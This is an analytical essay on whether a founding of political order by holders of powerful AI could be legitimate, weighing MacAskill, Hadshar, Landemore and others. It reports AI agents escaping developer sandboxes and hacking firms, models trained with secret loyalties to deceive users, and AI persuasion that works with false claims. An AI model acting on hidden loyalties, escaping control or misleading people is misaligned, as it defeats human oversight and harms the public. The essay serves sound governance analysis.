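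The loyalty could also be secret. An AI system might appear to serve an army or a ministry while really serving someone else. According to the report, the leader of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, particularly if AI systems had replaced the employees who might have noticed. Developers can already train models to deceive their users, but in 2025 the report described this deception as basic and easy to detect.

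Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. A company would have good reasons to restrict access to AI that can design weapons, but its chief executive might be exempt from the restrictions. The danger comes from a large gap between the AI a few people have and the AI everyone else has, because if everyone had equally capable AI, people could use it to protect themselves from each other.

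Workers would also lose their power to resist, because a general strike achieves little if machines do the work. This is comparable to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. The founder could replace his own supporters with AI too, so a general tempted to join the plot might be giving up his only protection.

Armies have already begun to replace soldiers on the battlefield with machines. Palladium's *War by Other Means* (2026) describes an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions using armed ground robots and drones, without sending in any soldiers. The article concludes that governments relying on such machines will have less to fear from popular uprisings. But soldiers piloted these machines remotely, so a commander who wanted to use them against protesters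 in Kyiv would still have needed the pilots to agree, a check that only machines operating without pilots would remove.

### The engineers who would be left

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that dictators can use AI to escape their dependence on other people. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which draws on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, he argues that AI only shifts the dependence to the engineers who maintain the systems. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so they can decide which threats he hears about and when. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians". After technical workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin exempted them from conscription, cut their firms' taxes and subsidized their mortgages.

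Countries that rent AI from abroad depend on foreigners too. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

There are other limits to what AI can do for a dictator. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that even if surveillance identifies dissidents, a regime still relies on henchmen who can disobey or defect. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, if a system for predicting who will cause trouble flags people on slight evidence, the police will punish many harmless people and cause a backlash, but if it flags them only on strong evidence, it will miss real opponents.

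These are good reasons to think that no ruler could do without people today. They are weaker for the AI in Forethought's hypothetical case, which could build and maintain its own successors. Gunitsky limits his claim to "the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon run themselves.

A few engineers are also a weaker check on a ruler than an army and a workforce. The praetorians who killed Pertinax had power over the emperor, but they used it to sell his throne, and the people of Rome had no part in the sale. A ruler can make fifty engineers rich, but he can't do that for millions of soldiers and workers, so he has to offer them something they can all enjoy, such as safe streets or fair courts. It therefore matters how many people could refuse to help a founder, and also how far their interests differ from everyone else's.

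### The reply from enforcement power

Suppose the founder lets every adult vote on a new constitution, publishes honest results and allows a simple majority to amend it. On paper he does better than the men at Philadelphia, who excluded women and enslaved people and made their constitution hard to amend. A leveller could then use the critics' earlier replies to argue that, if inclusiveness and reversibility make a founding less bad, a founding by someone who seized power with AI might be better than Madison's.

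The enforcement-power reply is that such provisions depend on someone being able to hold the founder to them. This applies to inclusiveness. Black South Africans could not vote under apartheid, but their resistance and labour mattered enough that the government had to negotiate. If the founder's machines do the work and the policing, the people he excludes cannot force him to let them in, and those he includes keep their vote only as long as he allows it.

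Reversibility fails for the same reason. A ruler who loses a referendum leaves office because officials, judges and soldiers treat the result as binding. If AI systems loyal to him have replaced all these people, voters cannot make him leave. The paper adds that he could use AI to pursue his goals far into the future, so even his death might not end his rule.

Later acceptance would also tell us little, since people under this founder would obey whether they loved him or hated him.

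A good score on one of the four measures can reasonably offset a bad score on another only if each score describes something people can rely on. A founder who needs nobody can withdraw everything that earned him his scores on the other three. We should therefore discount those scores heavily, but not to nothing, because a fair vote that he happens to respect is still better than no vote.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about how institutions fail, using central banks as an example. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one later. Because these checks work separately, one makes up for the weakness of another.

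Rost thinks this depends on an assumption nobody has needed to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People must be able to follow a government's reasons, judge its performance and tell when to contest its decisions. If a governing AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they could do none of these well, and the checks would all fail together.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks fails in one year out of ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same year about once in a thousand years. But if all three depend on the same ability, and people lose that ability in one year out of ten, all three checks will fail together about once in ten years.

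Rost writes about an AI system that governs under a limited mandate. His argument needs adjusting for a coup by people who use AI to rule, because subjects might fully understand a human dictator and still be unable to stop him. But the pattern is the same, because elections, courts and a free press, which work separately in normal times, all depend on people who will act against a ruler's wishes. A founder who no longer needs those people can disable all three at once.

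### Power that the ruler never uses

The founder might never break a promise. It is natural to ask whether his subjects would then have anything to complain about.

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks they would. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in her life, whether or not he ever uses it. For example, a landlord may be able to evict his lodger tonight without giving a reason. Even if he is kind and never does, she keeps her home only because of his kindness, and she thinks twice before complaining about the heating.

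As Rost explains, Pettit thinks a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. The AI founder's subjects have no such control, so on this view he wrongs them as soon as he no longer needs them, even if he only uses his power to build hospitals. Holders of powerful AI might dominate people even before any founding, if they could take over whenever they liked and nobody could prevent it.

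Pettit's idea of domination is much more convincing when one person can act without anyone else's agreement, as the AI founder can. Applied to groups, it may seem to imply that everybody dominates everybody, since any twenty people in a street could overpower the twenty-first. But those twenty would have to agree on a plan, and any of them could refuse or warn the victim.

### What persuasion does to acceptance

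The founder may hope that people will come to accept his rule sincerely, as the Japanese came to accept their constitution. Two of the four tests of acceptance are whether people had information their rulers did not control and whether opponents could organize. A ruler with very persuasive AI might ensure that few people wanted to oppose him.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI already is in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They published their plans for each in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system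 about something non-political.

The best human persuaders in every group except ordinary people recruited online could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The selected amateurs were the best of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
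|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected amateurs | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made more factual claims, but their small improvement could have been due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

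AI lost this lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. This let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

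In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, and 2,782 rated the proposals a second time. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

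One chat will therefore not make anybody loyal to a dictator. The participants had volunteered for paid online surveys, and people who don't want to talk to a government chatbot can close the window. But a ruler could have chatbots hold these conversations with people every week. After the experiment, participants returned to their usual newspapers and friends, which may be partly why the effect faded. A ruler who controlled the news, the schools and the chatbots could keep renewing the effect while cutting people off from anything that might weaken it.

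Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive models, the companies supplying them could decide which positions the models argue for. Holders of powerful AI could therefore influence public opinion before they tried to rule.

Later approval can still have value despite persuasive AI. AI might leave people better informed, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. If opponents of a new order could use equally capable AI, and people still supported the order after hearing both sides, that support would count for a lot. But a founder who needs nobody's help can decide whether opponents get to speak.

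### Conquerors and the atomic bomb

A leveller will point out that overwhelming force is nothing new. Colonial armies with machine guns faced people armed with spears, and from 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

To people conquered by colonial armies, an AI coup might not have seemed very different, because they too faced an enemy they could not defeat. The main difference is that colonial rulers needed other people, some of whom could expose what they did. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships took guns to King Leopold II's Congo and brought back rubber, with hardly any goods going out to pay for it. He concluded that Leopold's agents were using forced labour, and his campaign helped to make the king give up the colony in 1908, though by then many people had died. A ruler with an automated shipping office would not need clerks who might discover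 such abuses.

The American atomic monopoly was of limited use for ruling, because a bomb can destroy a city but can't collect its taxes or run its courts. Even after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, MacArthur governed the country through the Japanese government. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, whereas Forethought fears that the leading AI project could prolong its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

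So an AI coup might be no worse than the worst colonial conquests, at least if the founder treated people decently. But that does little to justify comparing the founder with Madison.

### Rival and open models

If several companies and governments had equally capable AI, any one of them that tried to take over the world would have to face the others. A would-be founder would need allies again, so the reply based on enforcement power would be much weaker.

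This is true, but someone could take over one country without dominating the rest. According to the report, the risk is much higher with a single leading project but still serious with several, because plotters need to control only enough of one country's armed forces to keep the rest of those forces from intervening. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an economy in which everybody owns an open-source AI system that works for them. Even then, he says, the army has to take orders from somebody. Being able to download a capable model does not give a person control of military force.

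Competition may also decrease, because training costs are rising, governments might merge projects for security reasons, and a company whose AI could do its research might pull far ahead. Forethought suggests ways to prevent this, such as buying military AI from several independent suppliers. Rost allows that several AI systems with different aims might check one another, which could change his conclusions about domination.

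### Systems that do not obey

In 2026 AI agents escaped the closed environments where developers were running them, hacked companies and probed government websites. If the AI holders can't control their own systems, perhaps they couldn't use those systems to control a country.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes these incidents seriously but doubts that they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks hard power is much harder to seize than many people in AI safety suggest, and that badly controlled military AI is a more immediate danger. He is writing about AI that acts on its own, but his doubts probably apply to human plotters too, since a plotter who can't trust his machines will still need people.

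Unreliable AI makes a successful coup less likely, but it doesn't make an attempt any more defensible. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew the AI was unreliable would be unwise to give it an army. He worries more about a president who wrongly believes the AI is loyal, because the coup could succeed and the AI might later take power from him. A founder who knows he can't control his AI systems is more to blame for the attempt, and even one who doesn't know can't keep his promises about how they will treat people.

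### Danger and illegitimacy

Someone might accept all of this and still say that it shows only that an AI founding would be dangerous, not that the founders would lack the right to rule. Something can be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the right to rule, as a badly run chemical plant is.

The objection is right about some of the dangers. If a robot soldier mistook a farmer for a fighter, the death would be terrible, but it would not determine who was entitled to govern. Domination is different because the subjects lose their say on the day of the coup, even if no machine ever harms anybody.

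The loss also affects legitimacy if Simmons is right that legitimacy depends on free consent. Existing states could still get more of that consent by giving people a real choice. But people can't freely consent to a founder who needs nobody while he can punish any refusal as he likes. He could promise never to punish refusal, but they would have only his word for it. So he would lack the right to rule and would find it very hard to acquire later.

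Even if legitimacy means only prior authorization, a founding by a few holders of powerful AI would still be worse than the one in Philadelphia because the rulers would dominate everyone else. In a working democracy, it would also be a usurpation.

### Soldiers loyal to democracy

In October 2026, Astral Codex Ten also published Alexander's proposal for keeping the old check on rulers without human soldiers. He argues that would-be tyrants in a democracy fail mainly because workers and soldiers believe in democratic rule and would turn against them. When AI replaces those workers and soldiers, whoever commands it could take over. Sharing command might not help, because if orders needed the approval of the president, the speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these officials could rule together as an oligarchy. Every order could instead require the direct approval of a majority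 of voters, but he doubts that anyone would set this up.

He therefore suggests training AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic.

Such soldiers would refuse to help a usurper, whether he ran a company or a country, and he could not bribe or frighten them. If the idea worked, nobody would have the enforcement power that makes an AI coup so much worse than earlier coups.

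But somebody has to write down what democracy means and train the machines to follow it. Forethought warns that this could be very difficult in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is, and that officers may not want machines that judge the legality of their orders. Secret loyalties could also mean that an army said to serve democracy really serves whoever built it.

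Refusing to help plotters might also not be enough to stop them. Davidson thinks they could succeed with a tenth of the forces if the rest did nothing during the confusion. Machines that protected democracy would therefore sometimes have to fight. They would first have to decide for themselves which side was democratic, and the Turkish generals who overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 also said they were protecting the republic.

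Alexander admits that his proposal is a way of handing over power, since the government would ultimately depend on AI systems that believed in democracy. He thinks democracies already rely on their soldiers in much the same way, and that relying on AI would be "just more final". That difference seems larger than he suggests, because human armies change as recruits arrive with new ideas, and a country can argue with its soldiers. If the AI systems had a slightly wrong idea of democracy and defended it perfectly, voters might have no way to correct them.

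## Proposals for a shared and temporary founding

Three proposals published in 2026 are meant to avoid an order that nobody can correct. They would let more people take part in decisions about AI and leave at least some of those decisions open. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote one, and co-wrote another with Rose Hadshar, who also worked on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Hélène Landemore wrote the third.

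### A coalition of democracies

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar start from the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will end up governing the world without having planned to. MacAskill uses "AGI" for AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. They point out that the project would have to choose the values its system follows, and would control it by default. If AI then improved very quickly, the project might soon be able to raise an army, disarm other states and stop anyone else from developing comparable AI. It might give some of this power back, "but that would be the project's choice."

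The two authors think a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. They would prefer a project run by several democratic governments under rules that expire. They describe the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and they hold its conclusions weakly. They claim only that the risk of an accidental world government counts in the plan's favour, not that the plan is best overall.

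They want several governments involved because one might turn authoritarian. As a simplified illustration, they give the leader of a democracy a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If the leaders of four countries all had to agree before the project could become an autocracy, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. This calculation assumes that the four risks are independent. Allied democracies face the same wars and recessions, and their politicians copy one another, so the real chance is probably higher. The calculation also assumes that no single country can act alone.

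MacAskill's companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), includes a draft treaty that sets voting shares. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. A further 10 percent would go to countries that stay on good terms with the project, and later members could buy the rest. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

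The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. This rule would give the allies a check, but it would also give the United States a veto, since everyone else together would own only 48 percent.

MacAskill admits that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population. He proposes it because he thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

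Kenya would have very little influence over the project. Half of the 10 percent reserve would be split equally between countries and half by population, so Kenya would get about 0.06 percent of the total. A country would need more than 1 percent of the investment to have a seat on the board. Kenya would also have to get the project's permission before anyone there trained a model above a certain size, and would lose all AI-related trade if it didn't. In return it would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If the project became as powerful as MacAskill and Hadshar fear, Kenya would have to rely on the founders to keep that promise.

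They would fix each country's votes in advance. Otherwise a country could gain votes by increasing its population, perhaps with artificial wombs or digital citizens. But they acknowledge that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations change, much as the equal representation of states has in the American Senate. They reject one vote per country, because about a hundred small countries would then have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States.

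Under the draft treaty, the members would have to replace these interim rules within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

### A convention with a trigger

In an article that Forethought lists under 26 January 2026, William MacAskill proposes a global convention that would begin when AI crossed a threshold marking the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI progress speeds up enormously. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, using technical tests, investment figures and economic data as guidelines.

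The United States would promise beforehand to pause development of its most advanced AI for one month at that point, and would convene the meeting. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not, for example, steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings, and protecting democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

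The delegates would give their views, but MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations and says Americans wrote almost all of its charter. The convention would close after a month unless the participants extended it, though its treaties could last much longer.

A month is a short time to write a constitution. The Massachusetts convention of 1788 took four weeks just to debate a finished text. MacAskill answers that most of the work on a new constitution often happens well before the drafters meet, and that announcing the convention early would give experts a reason to start. He is probably right, but whoever prepared the drafts would then have a lot of influence, as Madison did in 1787 because of his plan.

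The proposal's best feature is its timing. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far ahead of the rest, while others can still refuse to supply essential equipment or threaten to steal the models. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to keep working if the United States broke its promise. They would then have the kind of power the guards at Saint-Cloud had in 1799, though only until AI could do their research without them.

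MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties would be unenforceable because the United States would soon have all the power anyway. He replies that the United States might keep its promises without being forced to, or that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as moving AI development into an international project. The first reply relies on American goodwill, and the second needs something like the coalition, which would raise the same doubts about voting rules.

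### A worldwide consultation

Both of MacAskill's proposals begin with governments. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an article in Noema magazine from August 2026, begins with the public. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already called for giving ordinary people a part in governing AI. Landemore would still prefer meetings held in person in as many countries as possible, but she fears there may not be time. She therefore proposes three tiers, starting with the quickest:

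1. The companies that run the most popular chatbots ask people everywhere what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months, and show where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating, and revise it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

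People would vote in the ordinary sense only in the third tier. The process would have no final date, because each tier would correct or replace the previous tier's work. The result would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Like the White House accord, it would be unenforceable in court, but Landemore hopes that governments and campaigners would cite it and that ignoring it would have consequences. People could use it to judge a founder, but since a founder could ignore it, it would not by itself be a founding.

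Companies already have the technology to consult a great many people. In 2022 Meta ran online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways of collecting public opinion. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. These cases don't show that companies will do what people tell them.

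Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in using AI models to summarize what people want. The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person surveyed. Some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. A model's summary of what Nigerians want might therefore reflect their values less accurately than their own statements would. Landemore suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all. This is why she wants people to check the draft in the later tiers.

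The legal scholars Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier offer some support for dividing the work this way. They argue that making a constitution is a series of steps that need different amounts of public participation, and that AI could sensibly help with some of them. Sorting a million suggestions seems a better job for AI than deciding which to adopt.

### Counting people in powers of ten

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent, which is lower but still concerning.

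Their other reason is that a good future, in their view, needs a variety of moral views among the people who make decisions, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and the rest have to compromise. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. They conclude that including the rest of the world matters much less than avoiding autocracy.

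They measure the number of people with a say by its logarithm, the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. The coalition in this table has 800 million people, so the last step is exactly one order of magnitude. For 1787–88 the table uses 400,000 voters, about a tenth of the American population, although nobody knows the true number.

| Who has a say | People | Orders of magnitude above one ruler |
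|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0 |
| A group of ten | 10 | 1.0 |
| Delegates who attended the Philadelphia convention | 55 | 1.7 |
| American voters in 1787–88 | 400,000 | 5.6 |
| A coalition of democracies | 800 million | 8.9 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 9.9 |

The whole American population of nearly four million would score 6.6, so the voters of 1787–88 were about one order of magnitude short of including everybody. Ten holders of powerful AI who ruled the world would be 8.9 orders of magnitude short. On this scale, a founding by ten people would therefore be far less inclusive than the American one.

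But the scale has the odd result that a dictator who shares power with nine friends gains one order of magnitude, as much as a coalition of 800 million people that extends the vote to the other 7.2 billion.

A logarithm makes sense when each additional person adds less than the one before. Opinions are often like this, since the thousandth person in a survey rarely says anything new. MacAskill and Hadshar wanted to know whether the people in charge had heard enough different views, and a logarithm is a fair way to measure that. But it is a bad way to measure how many people a founding wrongs by excluding them, because the billionth person excluded loses as much as the first. If we count people instead, going from the coalition to everyone adds 72 times as many as going from one ruler to a hundred million.

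Even as a measure of variety, the logarithm overstates the coalition's range of views. MacAskill's nine founding members include no country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, so the missing views are not a random sample of the world's views. The count also depends on what "represented" means, since any dictator can claim to represent his whole country. The nine governments would speak for hundreds of millions of people, who would have a say only as long as they could dismiss their governments.

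Judging a government by the share of the world's people it answers to also has a strange result. A hundred million people are little more than 1 percent of the world, so by that measure a government answerable to all of them would hardly differ from a dictatorship. It would be much safer, though, because a hundred million voters can remove a would-be tyrant. The coalition may therefore protect well against autocracy and still wrong billions of people, and that protection does not lessen the wrong.

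### Exclusions that people could correct

Landemore admits that a text based on the answers of chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, because those users may not resemble the rest of humanity. But she says that every constitutional tradition people now treat as legitimate "started from an exclusion at least that serious." Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men. Later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion over time, rather than declaring them void.

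Someone defending rule by ten AI holders might cite this to argue that if excluding women did not permanently ruin the American Constitution, excluding nearly everyone might not permanently ruin theirs.

However, Landemore is defending a process that could reach a billion people or more, would force nothing on anyone, and would send its draft to assemblies free to reject it. She excuses the exclusion at the start because she expects people to correct it. A flawed start can be reasonable if it will be fixed and nobody is bound by it in the meantime.

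The corrections Landemore has in mind also needed people who could demand them. American women won the vote because they could organize, publish and persuade men who could already vote, and because politicians needed those men's support. People ruled by a small group that needed nobody's help would have no such leverage, so her remark does not excuse that group.

The remark is a little too generous even to the constitutions she means. The US Constitution did not protect women's right to vote until 1920, 132 years after ratification, which is a long time for an exclusion described as temporary. The remark also isn't true of every accepted constitution, since South Africans of all races elected the assembly that wrote theirs.

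Her later tiers might also never happen, because she makes the slower work depend on how much time there is. If companies ran the quick consultation and nobody paid for the assemblies, the companies could point to a document with a billion contributors while the people it missed were still waiting.

### Who sends the invitations

None of the conveners would have permission from everyone the results would affect. American and German voters elect leaders to govern their own countries, not to set up what might become a world government. Those leaders would be much like the delegates of 1787, who had a mandate for a smaller job. Whoever chose the expert panel for MacAskill's convention would also help decide when the founding began. Landemore addresses her appeal to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg by name, and says that such people may now be better placed than elected leaders to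 organize a global deliberation, which she calls "a strange but real option."

Because of the regress, whoever starts a process of this kind has to do so without permission. If that alone were a decisive objection, it would rule out every attempt to include more people and leave the decisions to whoever was ahead.

Calling a meeting is much less presumptuous than ruling. If a man invites everyone on his street to discuss the parking, nobody minds that he wasn't elected. They would mind if he also wrote the rules, counted the votes in private and had the losers' cars towed. So we should ask what else the conveners would control once everyone had arrived.

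In both of MacAskill's proposals, the United States would call the meeting and also have the most power in it. The delegates at Philadelphia at least had to submit their text to state conventions that could reject it. In Landemore's first tier, the companies would ask the questions and own the models that summarized the answers, which is uncomfortably close to Lucien Bonaparte's position in 1800. She wants the United Nations to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process. Giving the anonymized raw answers to universities in several countries would also help, since they could write their own summaries and publish any differences.

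### Why temporary bodies stay

MacAskill and Hadshar can say that their coalition would be temporary, so its founders would claim the right to set terms only for some years. Many decent governments have begun with people who had no mandate. According to *The Role of Interim Governments*, a 1992 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, all interim administrations lack a democratic mandate until free elections take place. But being temporary helps only if the founders leave on time.

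Interim constitutions have a mixed record. Zulueta-Fülscher (2015), in *Interim Constitutions*, a study for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, counted 30 adopted since 1990. Eighteen had led to a final constitution, as South Africa's did. Nine were still in force in September 2015, and further interim texts had replaced the other three. Some of the nine were only a year or two old and not necessarily overdue for replacement, but Eritrea's dated from 1992.

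Mali's rulers promised to end their transition in March 2024. International IDEA's *Mali's new charter allows unlimited terms for junta leader* (2025) reports that General Assimi Goïta instead gave himself a five-year mandate, which he can renew until the country is "pacified". Since he is also the one fighting the war, he can keep renewing the mandate for as long as he hasn't won. Two months before he received the mandate, the junta dissolved all political parties.

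South Sudan has had a transitional constitution since it became independent in 2011, and has never held a national election. It postponed the vote in 2022 and 2024, and Reuters' *South Sudan delays election to February 11 2027* reported in November 2026 that officials had moved it again, from December. allAfrica's *South Sudan's First Elections Won't Be Perfect*, an analysis from July 2026, describes how leaders justified each extension by promising to use the time to finish the transition, but never finished it.

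Zulueta-Fülscher cites several reasons for such delays. Drafters may have hurried, one side may gain from stalling, the people in charge may not want to share the drafting with the public, or institutions may be too weak to enforce what the parties agreed. She recommends that an interim constitution include an expiry date and deadlines for writing its replacement, and say what happens if the drafters miss them.

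Most of these countries were emerging from war, so they are a poor guide to how nine rich democracies would behave. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, describe a more encouraging precedent. The United States and its allies set up Intelsat to run a worldwide satellite communications system. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and committed it to convene talks on a permanent version. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The American share fell to a maximum of 40 percent, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role.

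A dominant founder therefore gave up its majority on roughly the schedule it had agreed to. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans were willing to wait, and the Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

AGI could reverse this. If the leading country's advantage grew during the interim period, each year it would have less reason to compromise, and the others would have less to bargain with. MacAskill and Hadshar say the United States might then be less willing to accept such a deal. They leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

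MacAskill's draft proposes two safeguards against this problem. Leaders of all the founding members would have switches to shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold a piece of the encrypted models, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These are much better than a promise, because they restore the need for other people's help. But MacAskill isn't sure that the encryption is technically possible, and half the data centres would be in the United States. The safeguards would also cover only the project's own systems, so a country that used AGI to design a second system elsewhere might no longer care about the switches.

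This makes the proposed deadline look too late. If AGI leads quickly to overwhelming power, five years after AGI is about the worst time to ask the most powerful member to accept a smaller share. MacAskill and Hadshar want to wait because people will understand the problem better by then and will have AI to help them think about it. That is sensible, but a better understanding will not help the other members much if they can no longer refuse what the most powerful member wants.

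The members could begin by settling only the rules that keep later changes possible. These would include who can switch off the data centres, who holds the pieces of the models, and a requirement that the AI not be loyal to any one country or person, which the draft treaty already suggests. The members would need to agree on these rules before AGI, at about the time MacAskill proposes for his convention, when the other countries could still leave and take their chip-making equipment with them. Questions such as how to divide resources in space could wait for better-informed people.

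The members should also make delay harmful to whoever would otherwise benefit from it. If the old shares continued after the deadline passed without an agreement, the United States would keep its 52 percent by refusing every offer. The treaty could instead automatically lower the American share to 40 percent, or bar the project from training larger models until the members had agreed on new rules. An American president might well reject those terms now, but he would have even less reason to accept them once his country had the lead.
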